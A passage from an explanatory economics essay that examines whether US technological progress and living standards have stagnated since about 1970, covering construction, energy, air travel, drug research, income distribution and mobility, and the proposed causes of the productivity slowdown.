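These figures all describe production in the United States rather than technology. Output per hour in American computer factories fell by 0.4 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, even though computers kept improving. Most of the production had moved to Asia, and Gordon and Ryu calculate that by 2018 imports made up 84 percent of the American supply of computers and electronics. They also argue that imports did wider damage by closing plants and squeezing profits, after which firms cut back on investment and research. On official figures, American factories produced no more in 2023 than in 2000. Between 2015 and 2024, Chinese factories went from 51 robots per 10,000 workers to 567, while American factories went from 176 to 307. Some of what looks like technological stagnation in American manufacturing is therefore progress that happened in another country.

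### Construction

Construction is the strongest evidence of stagnation in the physical economy. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) found that construction productivity grew faster than productivity in the US economy as a whole through the 1950s and well into the 1960s, then began to fall. Output per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, though the Richmond Fed cites a later version of the paper in which the fall is a little over 30 percent. Manufacturing output per worker, by contrast, rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

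A fall that large looks like a statistical error, so Goolsbee and Syverson searched for one. Errors in counting workers could not explain it, because three separate counts of construction workers agreed closely and none jumped in the late 1960s, when the decline began. Builders also kept investing, and their capital per worker grew slightly faster than in the rest of the economy.

The remaining possible explanation was the price index, which makes output look too low if it rises too fast. Until 1969 construction prices rose by 2.4 percent a year, the same as prices in general. From 1970 they rose by 5.5 percent a year, against 3.4 percent for the economy. If they had kept rising at the general rate, measured productivity in construction would have nearly kept up with the rest of the economy. Whether construction productivity fell so far behind therefore depends on whether building really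 became so much more expensive.

Goolsbee and Syverson found no sign that wages or materials prices had pushed up the price of buildings. Materials prices followed general inflation, construction wages grew only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than wages elsewhere, and profit margins barely changed. Either builders were using more labour and materials for each building, or buildings were improving in ways the index missed.

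Goolsbee and Syverson avoided relying on the price index by counting houses. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 houses per worker a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. The average house grew from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020, so they also measured floor area per worker. By that measure, the productivity of single-family builders rose 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy, and that of apartment builders showed no clear trend.

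This is persuasive evidence against rapid hidden progress, but it doesn't confirm a 40 percent fall. Floor area doesn't reflect better insulation, wiring or air conditioning, and homes are only part of construction. Earlier researchers who built more careful price indexes for particular kinds of building found smaller declines and, in some cases, modest growth. The true trend may be closer to flat, but half a century without improvement would still be stagnation.

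The cause remained unexplained. Goolsbee and Syverson found that builders were getting less output from each unit of materials, and that states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of the country's construction, as they would if efficient firms took business from inefficient ones. Neither finding explains why the problem began around 1970. American building rules are unlikely to be the only cause, because construction productivity also fell in 16 of 29 OECD countries between 1996 and 2019.

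### Energy

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, made a more ambitious version of Thiel's complaint about energy in his 2018 book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, arguing that progress stalled because energy use did. According to Next Big Idea Club's digest of the book, energy per American grew 2 percent a year from George Washington's time until the 1970s. Hall calls this trend the Henry Adams Curve, after the historian who wrote about the growth of coal power. The curve then flattened, and in Hall's view people's ability to improve their lives with technology stopped growing too.

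The trend was weaker than Hall made it look. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022) points out that he cut off the bottom of his chart and left out firewood, although wood was America's largest energy source until the 1880s. With wood included, energy use per person hardly grew for most of the nineteenth century. It grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1897 to 1973, peaked at 12 kilowatts in 1979, and fell to about 10 by 2022. The break in the 1970s is real, but it ended less than a century of growth, not two centuries.

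Energy use per person has fallen a little further since. The United States consumed 96 quadrillion British thermal units in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). For a population of about 340 million, that averages 9.4 kilowatts per person.

Whether this is bad news depends on the reason, which an identity helps to show:

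energy per person = GDP per person × energy per dollar of GDP

EPRINC's *U.S. Energy Intensity 1949-2025* (2026) reports that energy use per dollar of GDP fell by 1.6 percent a year, so that a dollar of GDP in 2025 took 30 percent of the energy it took in 1949. If GDP per person grows by 1.6 percent a year and energy use per dollar falls at the same rate, energy use per person stays flat. Flat energy use is therefore compatible with healthy progress, but also with scarcity, or with a country importing steel and cement that it used to make with its own fuel.

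Hall reasonably answers that efficiency had been improving since the first steam engines, and that for most of that time people used the savings to do more, so better efficiency alone can't explain why energy use stopped rising. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, sums up his position as "more is more" and notes that flying cars and regular space travel would need far more energy than people use now. But those technologies are missing for several reasons, and a chart of energy use cannot show that a lack of energy was the decisive one.

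The cost of producing energy is a better test, and it shows considerable progress. When Thiel complained about expensive oil in 2011, drillers had only begun to extract oil and gas from shale by injecting water and sand into the rock at high pressure. American oil and gas output grew by 7.0 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour has grown by 7.1 percent a year since then, faster than in American computer factories.

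Solar power has improved even more. Solar panels cost over $100 per watt of capacity in 1976 and about 40 cents in 2019, adjusted for inflation, and the price has kept falling. Lithium-ion battery packs, which store solar power for the evening and run electric cars, have become more than 90 percent cheaper since 2010. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that new solar plants and batteries displaced gas-fired power during many hours of the day in 2025.

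Panel prices overstate the benefit to households, because households also pay for installation, power lines and backup supply. All renewable sources, including hydropower and wood, provided only about 9 percent of American energy in 2025. Electricity use is rising again after five flat years. It grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, according to *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, though part of the increase comes from data centres.

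### Transport

Air travel was Thiel's clearest example, and he described the facts correctly. Airliners now cruise at 480 to 510 knots, compared with 525 for the Boeing 707 of the 1960s, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. Concorde flew from London to New York in three hours (Fortune, 2025), and the trip now takes about seven. NZ Herald's *43 years on* reports that flights between Wellington and Sydney are scheduled to take 20 minutes longer than in the mid-1970s.

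Fuel is the main reason airliners have not become faster since the 1960s. Air resistance rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and the large, efficient engines on modern airliners work best a little below the speeds of the 1960s. Fortune describes University of Cambridge research which found that flying about 15 percent slower than today would save 5 to 7 percent of the fuel but add about 50 minutes to an Atlantic crossing. Engineers did build a faster airliner, Concorde, but few passengers would pay to fly on it.

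Passengers also want more than speed. Flights have become safer and use less fuel, and *The Speed of Commercial Jets* (2017), a blog essay, estimates that average fares have fallen by about half, though it credits deregulation more than technology. Longer-range aircraft have shortened some journeys by removing a stop. So aircraft stopped getting faster, but speed is a poor measure of other kinds of progress. The strongest point in Thiel's favour is that the earlier improvements came together. The first jets were faster than propeller aircraft and soon cheaper to run, whereas later designers had to trade speed against running costs.

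Progress in land travel has varied by country. The United States has no extensive high-speed rail network. China had almost none in 2005 and now has more than 45,000 kilometres, with trains that run at up to 350 kilometres an hour. Japan opened the first high-speed line in 1964, so China's expansion is more the spread of an old technology than the invention of a new one, but it cut the journey time between Beijing and Shanghai by more than half.

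Spaceflight has made real technical progress. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that the Space Shuttle had cost $54,500 per kilogram carried to low orbit, against a list price of $2,700 on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. But the Shuttle was unusually expensive. Compared with Jones's average of $18,500 for launches between 1970 and 2000, the drop is about sevenfold rather than twentyfold. Most of the drop came from cheaper design and manufacturing, before SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster in 2017. Reuse then allowed the company to fly far more often, with more than 130 launches in 2024. Few people buy rocket launches, so this progress reaches the public mainly through satellite services.

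### Medicine

The best-known evidence of stagnation in medicine is a ratio. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors divided the number of new drugs approved in the United States by the drug industry's spending on research, adjusted for inflation. They found that the number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called the pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law backwards. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

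The ratio of new drugs to research spending reflects how much it costs to develop a drug, but people often misread it as a measure of how many drugs are produced. If the number of drugs approved each year stays the same while research budgets grow by 8 percent a year, the ratio halves every nine years. That is roughly what happened for much of the period. The ratio also gives a cure for hepatitis C the same weight as the tenth drug for high blood pressure.

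The decline appears to have stopped around 2010, although Gordon and Ryu still cite the nine-year halving in 2026. A 2020 follow-up co-written by Scannell found that the number of drugs per billion dollars had risen modestly since 2010. The American regulator approved about two dozen new drugs a year in the 2000s and 50 in 2024. Some of the recovery reflects a move towards cancers and rare diseases, which allow smaller trials. Gordon and Ryu also cite estimates by the consultancy Deloitte that the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch almost doubled between 2010 and 2018. Even a doubling of the number of drugs per billion dollars would recover only a small part of the 80-fold fall, so drug research remains far less efficient than it was in 1960.

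Meanwhile some of the drugs have been remarkable. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. By December, British and American regulators had authorised a vaccine that prevented 95 percent of symptomatic cases in its main trial. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. The new vaccine carried messenger RNA, genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. No company had brought this method to market before. Governments also paid for factories in advance and let companies overlap the stages of testing, so the speed was partly due to organisation and money.

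For decades, drugs had done little to treat obesity. In a trial published in 2021, people who took semaglutide, a drug that imitates a gut hormone, lost about 15 percent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2 percent for those on a placebo. In a trial published a year later, people on the highest dose of a newer drug, tirzepatide, lost about 21 percent in 72 weeks.

Official productivity data show none of this. According to the BLS, output per hour in pharmaceutical manufacturing fell by 0.7 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, as these products reached the market. The price indexes behind these figures do not properly account for new drugs that do things no old drug could. Health data are therefore more informative about progress in medicine than productivity data.

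### How clear is the line between bits and atoms?

Computing has also needed more research effort to keep advancing. Gordon and Ryu cite a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as four decades earlier. Drug companies and chipmakers both had to work harder for each advance, but only the chipmakers' extra effort was enough to keep progress going at the old rate.

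The two categories also overlap. A chip is a physical product, made of the same kind of material as a solar cell. Lithium-ion batteries first found a market in video cameras, laptops and phones, and carmakers benefited later. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation*, a reply to Thiel's 2025 interview with Douthat, argues that digital technologies reshape physical industries, from logistics to drug discovery, and that Thiel's contrast between digital and physical progress hides this. The essay gives no figures, and construction is a strong counterexample, since builders have had computers for as long as everyone else.

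The division between standardized and one-off production fits the evidence somewhat better than the division between physical and digital. The largest gains came in things that factories make by the million to a standard design, such as chips, solar cells and battery cells, where producers learn from each batch how to make the next one more cheaply. Gains were smallest where workers build something different on every site. Drug research has a similar handicap, because companies have to test each new product on thousands of people. But the pattern has large exceptions. American food and cement factories also make standard products in bulk, and they did badly.

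Rapid progress in a few physical industries can coexist with slow growth overall, because an industry's effect on the average depends on its size. One that makes up 1 percent of the economy and improves by 10 percent a year adds about 0.1 percentage points to national growth. Modest gains in a large industry like construction would have raised the average more than rapid gains in a small one like rocketry. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that if construction productivity had risen by 1 percent a year since 1970 instead of falling by 1 percent, output per worker across the economy would have grown 0.18 percentage points a year faster, making Americans about 10 percent more productive by 2020.

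## Have living standards stagnated too?

Most Americans have higher incomes than their counterparts had in 1970, but incomes have grown slowly, and those of ordinary households have grown more slowly than average income. People who say living standards have stagnated may mean that the whole economy grew too slowly, or that ordinary people got too little of the growth. Faster technological progress would help with the first problem, but it would not by itself change who receives the gains.

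An identity separates the two complaints:

typical income = average income × (typical income ÷ average income)

Better technology raises average income, but the ratio of middle incomes to the average depends on how people divide that income. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns against US government debt, reports that average household income before federal taxes and means-tested benefits grew by 88 percent between 1982 and 2022, after inflation, but by only 48 percent in the middle fifth of households. That is about 1.0 percent a year for the middle fifth, compared with 1.6 percent for the average. This gap of 0.6 percentage points is half the size of the post-1970 slowdown in the growth of output per hour in Gordon's data, so complaints about slow growth and about its unequal distribution both have merit.

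### Household income and hourly pay

The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) puts median household income, which half of households exceed, at $87,460 in 2025. *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) gives the 1967 figure as $56,230 in the same dollars. The median therefore rose 56 percent in 58 years, or 0.8 percent a year. The 2025 figure is a record, but it is only 2.5 percent above 2019 because high inflation had pushed the median down to $81,460 by 2022. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, notes that median incomes also made essentially no progress between 2000 and 2014, a period with two recessions.

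In the best-known official US series on hourly pay, the average earnings of production and non-managerial workers, adjusted for consumer prices, were slightly lower in 2018 than in 1973. The series exaggerates the stagnation because it leaves out health insurance and other benefits, and because its price index overstated inflation in the 1970s.

Much depends on the choice of measure. The Cato Institute compared several for 1967–2024, and the Tax Foundation's Watson and Kraschel, in *After Pandemic Relief Ended, CBO Shows Federal Taxes Remained Progressive in 2022*, summarised the figures that include taxes and benefits:

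| Measure, adjusted for inflation | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income | 1967–2024 | 53% | 0.7% |
| Median personal income | 1967–2024 | 71% | 0.9% |
| Median family income | 1967–2024 | 74% | 1.0% |
| Median family income, other price index | 1967–2024 | 88% | 1.1% |
| Lowest fifth, after taxes and benefits | 1979–2022 | 100% | 1.6% |
| Middle three fifths, after taxes and benefits | 1979–2022 | 65% | 1.2% |
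| Highest fifth, after taxes and benefits | 1979–2022 | 144% | 2.1% |

The last three rows are averages rather than medians, and they start later. Household income grew more slowly than the income of families (relatives who live together), partly because more people now live alone. The average household shrank from about 3.3 people in 1967 to about 2.5 today. Two people can share a kitchen and a heating bill, so economists often divide a household's income by the square root of its size. With that adjustment, median household income rose nearly 80 percent rather than 56 percent.

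The "other price index" is the personal consumption expenditures index. It allows for people switching to cheaper goods when prices change, which the Census Bureau's measure does only from 2000 onwards. Using it instead of the Census Bureau's measure adds 14 percentage points to the growth of family income after inflation, even though the dollar incomes are the same.

Taxes and benefits matter most for the poorest households. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) reports that public health insurance for people on low incomes was worth 9 percent of the lowest fifth's other income in 1979 and 48 percent in 2022. The insurance makes those households better off, but they can't spend it on rent. They paid about 10 percent of their income in federal taxes in the 1980s and 1.4 percent in 2022. Government policy therefore accounts for much of the doubling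 of their income, and technology helped mainly by enlarging the economy that the government taxes.

Inequality after taxes and benefits has risen since 1979, but most of the rise came before 2000. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of the US Income Distribution* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.440 in 2000 and 0.434 in 2022, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. This helps the stagnation argument, because widening inequality after taxes cannot explain why typical incomes grew so slowly after 2000.

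### The dispute over the bottom half

Economists disagree about whether the poorer half of Americans gained anything before taxes and benefits. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the group's average pre-tax income was virtually the same in 2019 as in 1979. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, found that the group's average income rose by more than a third before tax and by two thirds after taxes and benefits.

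Both teams started from tax returns, which cover only about 60 percent of national income. The rest includes health insurance that employers provide, profits that companies keep, and income that people hide from the tax authorities. Researchers have to decide who received it. For 2014, Auten and Splinter put the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income 6 percentage points lower than Piketty and his colleagues did. They traced 2.0 of those points to hidden business income, 1.0 to retirement income and 0.7 to corporate taxes.

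Piketty and his colleagues assumed that people hide business income in proportion to what they report, which attributes much of the hidden income to the rich. Auten and Splinter relied on tax audits. In a reply published in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter cited audit research in which the top 1 percent by reported income accounted for only 5 percent of underreporting. Piketty and his colleagues cite 27 percent from the same line of research, but that figure is based on ranking people by income after correcting for what they hid. Both figures can be right, because someone who earns $2 million and reports $50,000 is in the top 1 percent only after the correction. Audits also miss the most sophisticated evasion, as the Tax Policy Center's *Measuring Income Inequality* points out, and the richest taxpayers do most of it.

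The most damaging criticism of Auten and Splinter is that they assigned much of partnerships' untaxed income to the wrong people. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024), in their comment on *Income Inequality in the United States*, showed that American partnerships deducted $589 billion for the declining value of their assets in 2019, when the national accounts put the true decline at $178 billion. The $411 billion difference is income that nobody paid tax on. Auten and Splinter's code assigned most of this kind of income to sole proprietors, such as self-employed drivers and farmers. The top 1 percent earn 80 percent of taxable partnership income but only 15 percent of sole proprietors' income. Together with a smaller error of the same type, this lowered the top 1 percent's estimated share of income by close to 2 percentage points in 2019.

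This looks like a mistake rather than a difference of judgement, and it matters a good deal for the top 1 percent but less for everyone else. Moving 2 percent of national income to the top 1 percent would lower the average income of the other 99 percent by a little over 2 percent, which is small compared with the gains Auten and Splinter report.

Their assumptions about capital income are also hard to accept. They imply that the top 1 percent's share of untaxed capital income fell from 21 to 16 percent between 1979 and 2019, while its share of taxed capital income rose from 22 to 45 percent. But Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* notes that the top 1 percent's share of wealth rose by 7.5 percentage points between 1989 and 2019.

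Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, compared the main estimates and found that the top 1 percent's share of income in recent years ranges from under 9 percent to almost 25 percent, depending on the definition. They declined to call any estimate correct. The two teams do agree that the poorer half's income before taxes and benefits grew more slowly than the national average.

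### Do children earn more than their parents?

Many people judge their progress against their parents' lives. In *The fading American dream*, Chetty, Grusky and colleagues (2017) estimated the share of Americans whose family income at about 30 was higher, after inflation, than their parents' had been at about the same age. The share fell from 92 percent of those born in 1940 to 50 percent of those born in 1984. The fall was steeper for children of better-off parents. Between the 1940 and 1980 birth years, the share fell from 94 to 70 percent for children of parents at the 10th percentile of income, and from 88 to 33 percent for children of parents at the 90th.

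The calculation needs the distribution of parents' incomes, the distribution of children's incomes, and the link between them, which is the chance that a child of parents at a given income rank reaches each rank in the children's distribution. Census and survey data provide the two distributions, but tax records provide the link only for people born since 1980. Chetty and colleagues assumed the link was the same for people born earlier, then tested every plausible alternative. For people born in 1940, the share with higher incomes than their parents stayed between 84 and 98 percent. The link made little difference because incomes had risen so much and so widely.

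They then asked what would have happened to people born in 1980 if one thing about the economy had been different:

| Scenario | Share earning more than their parents |
|---|---|
| Born in 1980, actual growth and distribution | 50% |
| Born in 1980, with growth as fast as the 1940 group had | 62% |
| Born in 1980, with growth shared as it was for the 1940 group | 80% |
| Born in 1940, actual growth and distribution | 92% |

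Faster growth alone would have reversed 12 points of the 42-point fall, while sharing the actual growth more equally would have reversed 30. Extra growth lifts relatively few people above their parents' income because so much of today's income goes to a small number of high earners. Chetty and colleagues calculate that, with the present distribution, the economy would have to grow by more than 6 percent a year to restore the mobility of the 1940 group. American business output has grown by 2.7 percent a year since late 2019.

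This result is a problem for the stagnation argument. If AI restored the growth of the 1950s and 1960s but income were distributed as it is now, nearly four in ten people would still earn less than their parents did.

However, the starting point makes the past look better than it was. Some of the parents' incomes for the 1940 group come from the 1940 census, when the country was just emerging from the Great Depression. The people born in 1984 turned 30 in 2014, at the end of a long period without growth in median incomes. Still, the result holds up when the researchers use other price indexes or count taxes and benefits.

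Comparisons of whole generations are more encouraging. In *Has Generational Progress Stalled?*, Corinth and Larrimore (2026) compared generations' incomes after taxes and benefits at ages 36–40. The median household income of Millennials, the generation born from the early 1980s, was 20 percent higher than that of the previous generation. The gain had been 36 percent for the Silent Generation, born before the end of the Second World War, and 26 percent for the Baby Boomers who followed. Progress has slowed but continued. The two studies are compatible, because a generation's median income can rise by a fifth while many of its members still have lower incomes than their own parents did, especially if those parents were well off.

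The United States is near the bottom in international comparisons. Manduca, Hell and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in Absolute Income Mobility in North America and Europe*, studied eight countries. According to the University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *New paper explores declining income mobility around the world* (2024), about 55 percent of 30-year-olds in Canada and Finland earn more than their parents did, against 50 percent in the United States, and the share held much steadier in Norway and the Netherlands. Manduca and colleagues attribute most of the differences between countries to inequality. Productivity growth in western Europe slowed more than in America, so a country can evidently lose growth without losing as much mobility. (Norway also had oil.)

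### Health, housing and time

Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 71 years in 1970 to almost 79 in 2010, then stalled. It fell to about 76 during the pandemic and had only returned to about 79 by 2024. A shortage of medical technology probably doesn't explain the stall, because people in Japan and much of western Europe live several years longer with much the same drugs and equipment, while Americans die more often from overdoses, guns and road accidents.

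Housing has become harder to buy. A typical new house cost about 2.7 times the median household income in 1970 and about 5 times in 2024. Most of the increase is because new houses are about 50% larger, though the extra space doesn't help buyers who wanted a smaller house. Real income figures already account for housing costs, but they use a national average, so they overstate the progress of people in expensive cities.

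The recent slowdown looks milder when free time is counted. In *Has Intergenerational Progress Stalled?* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Corinth and Larrimore found that progress slowed for Generation X and Millennials because these generations' working hours stopped growing. With hours held constant, their market incomes rose by more than the Baby Boomers' had. Some of the earlier gains came from women moving from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. When a woman does this, household income rises by her whole wage, but the family loses the cooking and childcare she used to do in those hours. Clarke and Kopczuk cite an estimate that counting such unpaid work would have added more than 25 percent to American GDP in 2020.

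### Labour's share of output

Whether AI-led growth will raise living standards depends on how much of it reaches workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 52.7 percent of the output of American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while hourly pay and benefits rose 0.7 percent after inflation. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7 percent.

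Profits only partly explain why pay fell behind. Pay can also lag when consumer prices rise faster than the prices businesses charge for their own output. NPR's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026) reports that the war with Iran had pushed inflation up again. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, says productivity gains should let businesses pay more in the long run.

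Some of the other 47.3 percent replaces worn-out equipment and software, and some goes to pension funds rather than to the rich. But most households live mainly on their wages, so when labor's share falls, they gain less from growth than you would expect from the productivity figures.

The labour share would have to fall a long way to cancel the benefits of growth for workers. Suppose output per hour rises by 25 percent over ten years, and consumer prices rise in line with business prices. If the labour share stays constant, hourly pay also rises by 25 percent. For pay to stay flat, the share would have to drop from 52.7 percent to about 42 percent. In most circumstances, then, faster growth would still raise the pay of people who keep their jobs. The outlook is worse if AI mostly replaces workers, because the share could fall quickly and some people would have no wage. Governments could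 tax the profits and distribute the revenue, much as benefits have raised the incomes of the poorest fifth since 1979, but that would require legislation.

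## Why did growth slow, and was caution to blame?

Economists disagree about why growth slowed, but caution about technology probably explains only a small part of the slowdown. What would help depends on the cause. AI systems that do research might revive growth if research has become less productive, but if safety rules and planning laws are the obstacle, they would hinder AI as well.

*Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022) suggests three tests for any proposed cause. The cause must be large enough to explain the slowdown, come before it, and apply in most of the countries where growth slowed. Each of the popular explanations has trouble meeting at least one of these tests.

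### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort by the number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise for scientists doesn't count as extra research. Research productivity is the growth rate of whatever the research is meant to improve, such as crop yields or the TFP of a whole economy, divided by the number of researchers. Most growth models had treated research productivity as constant, which implies that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at the same rate forever.

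Moore's law shows how the calculation works. Doubling every two years means growth of about 35 percent a year. Call the research effort of 1971 one unit, so that one unit of effort produced 35 percent growth. By 2014 the industry was using 18 units to get the same 35 percent, so each unit produced:

35 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9 percent

A research force the size of 1971's would now need about 36 years to double the number of transistors on a chip. Estimates of how far research productivity has fallen depend on which firms' research is counted, but the industry-wide ones range from 8-fold to 26-fold.

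Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the areas they examined. Research to improve corn and soybean seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at roughly the same pace. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they studied. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen by almost half, which makes research productivity 41 times lower. Nintil, a blog about science, mentions a follow-up that applied the method outside the United States and found similar results. One likely reason for the decline is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors now file their first patents later in life and work in larger teams.

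The result comes partly from Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as a percentage improvement. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and means adding billions today. Measured by transistors added per researcher, research productivity has risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their definition suits the stagnation argument, which is about growth rates.

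A newer study disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research have risen, and firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster productivity growth, much as they did before. The growth that patents don't account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. A firm can file several patents for one invention, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter. But the dispute affects what AI could do for growth. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, adding researchers is the obvious remedy if Bloom and colleagues are right, but a much less obvious one if the obstacle lies elsewhere.

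Timing is the bigger problem for this explanation. Since the 1930s research productivity has fallen by 5.1 percent a year and research effort has risen by 4.3 percent, so the TFP growth rate has shrunk by about 0.8 percent of its value each year. At that pace it would take nearly 90 years to halve. Yet TFP growth in American business fell by three quarters around 1973. Slower growth in research spending during the 1970s may have contributed to that drop. But research spending did not fall as a share of GDP between 1995 and 2015, so it cannot explain the second slowdown.

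### Did the great inventions come only once?

Robert Gordon argues that growth slowed because the century after 1870 brought an unusual cluster of inventions that nobody can repeat, including electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine and antibiotics. Such inventions raise output permanently but raise its growth rate only while they spread. If electric motors increase a country's output by 20 percent over 20 years, growth is about 0.9 percentage points a year higher for those two decades, and then the boost ends. In Gordon's view, inventions since 1970 have mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, and have done much less for housing, clothing or transport.

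This explanation fits the history well. Electric motors took about four decades to replace steam because factory owners had to reorganise their plants to get the benefit, so inventions of the 1880s could plausibly speed up growth in the 1920s and later. It also explains why Europe and Japan, which adopted many of the same inventions after the Second World War, slowed down later than the United States. On a smaller scale, the economist John Fernald found that the American interstate highways raised productivity while the network was being built and that the effect then faded, since the gain from first connecting a country's cities comes only once.

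But nobody has measured how much growth each invention added, so Gordon's case rests on timing and historical judgement. His forecast is weaker than his account of the past. The economic historian Joel Mokyr replies that the century's most important product was better scientific methods and instruments, which will keep leading to inventions. Others think that digital technology is still at the stage electricity had reached around 1900. Goldin and colleagues tested this by looking for changes that accompanied earlier technologies of that importance, such as more new firms, young firms outgrowing old ones and rising interest rates. They did not find most of these changes, but their data predated the widespread use of generative AI.

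### Is slow growth a by-product of success?

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, thinks that most of the recent slowdown came from things people wanted. American GDP per person grew by 2.25 percent a year in 1950–2000 and by 1.00 percent in 2000–2016. Vollrath (2021), in *Fully Grown*, a presentation of his book, divides the difference as follows:

| Cause | Reduction in growth, percentage points a year |
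|---|---|
| Smaller families and ageing | 0.80 |
| Spending shifting from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Workers and firms replacing one another less often | 0.15 |
| People moving to other places less often | 0.10 |
| Taxes, regulation, trade and inequality | 0 |
| Total | 1.25 |

The largest part of the slowdown was mostly demographic. As the generation born after the war took jobs, the share of Americans who worked rose, adding 0.45 percentage points a year to growth in 1950–2000. As that generation retired, the share fell, subtracting 0.35 points a year in 2000–2016, a swing of 0.80 points. Fewer young workers replaced the retirees because birth rates had fallen, which Vollrath, in an essay for the LSE's business blog, attributes to higher pay, better contraception and wider opportunities for women. Few people would give those up for faster growth. Americans also chose shorter hours. Clancy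 reports in *The Slowdown We Wanted* that the average working week fell from 39 hours in 1965 to 34 in 2017.

The shift to services reduces growth because productivity tends to rise faster in goods than in services. A factory may make the same laptop with half the workers, but a restaurant that halves its staff gives worse service. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

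Imagine an economy of 100 workers, half making laptops and half teaching. Each worker at first produces one unit a year. Productivity in laptops keeps doubling, productivity in teaching never changes, and people always want equal numbers of laptops and lessons. Workers then have to move from the factory to the classroom:

| Laptops per worker | Workers making laptops | Workers teaching | Units of each produced | Growth since previous row |
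|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |

Growth falls by two thirds even though laptop technology improves as fast as ever. The "cost disease" is the accompanying rise in the price of services relative to manufactured goods. Schools have to match factory wages to keep their teachers, so each time laptop productivity doubles, the price of a lesson doubles relative to the price of a laptop. Expensive schooling and health care can therefore be a sign of progress in manufacturing.

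The real effect is much smaller than in this example, because people do buy more goods when they get cheaper and some services improve. According to Baily and colleagues, TFP grew by 0.57 percent a year in American services between 2004 and 2023, and fell slightly in manufacturing. Goldin and colleagues found that changes in the mix of industries explain very little of the slowdown after 2005, except in Germany. Productivity growth slowed within industries, and Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* finds Vollrath less convincing on why this happened.

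Vollrath also addresses a narrower question than the one the stagnation argument raises. Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, notes that the book covers the years after 2000, not the break in growth around 1970. It mostly explains why income per person grew more slowly, which retirements can cause without any change in technology. Vollrath has much less to say about why growth in output per hour slowed.

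### Did regulation and fear of risk slow growth?

Rules can slow growth by raising costs, delaying projects and leaving investors unsure what regulators will allow. The timing of the first slowdown fits this explanation, because the US government greatly expanded environmental and safety rules in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But the Reagan administration slowed the growth of regulation in the 1980s, and productivity growth stayed weak until the mid-1990s. Vollrath attributes none of the later slowdown to regulation, because more heavily regulated American states and industries grew, if anything, faster. That correlation doesn't rule out harm from regulation, since booming industries may attract more rules. Some benefits of regulation, such as cleaner air, don't count towards GDP, so rules can lower measured growth while making people better off.

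A national average could still hide serious damage to particular technologies, and nuclear power is the obvious candidate. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American reactors cost about $1,000 per kilowatt to build in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Construction times rose from 40–60 months to 150–200 months or more. The accident worsened a trend that had already begun. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* reports that costs rose 190 percent among reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

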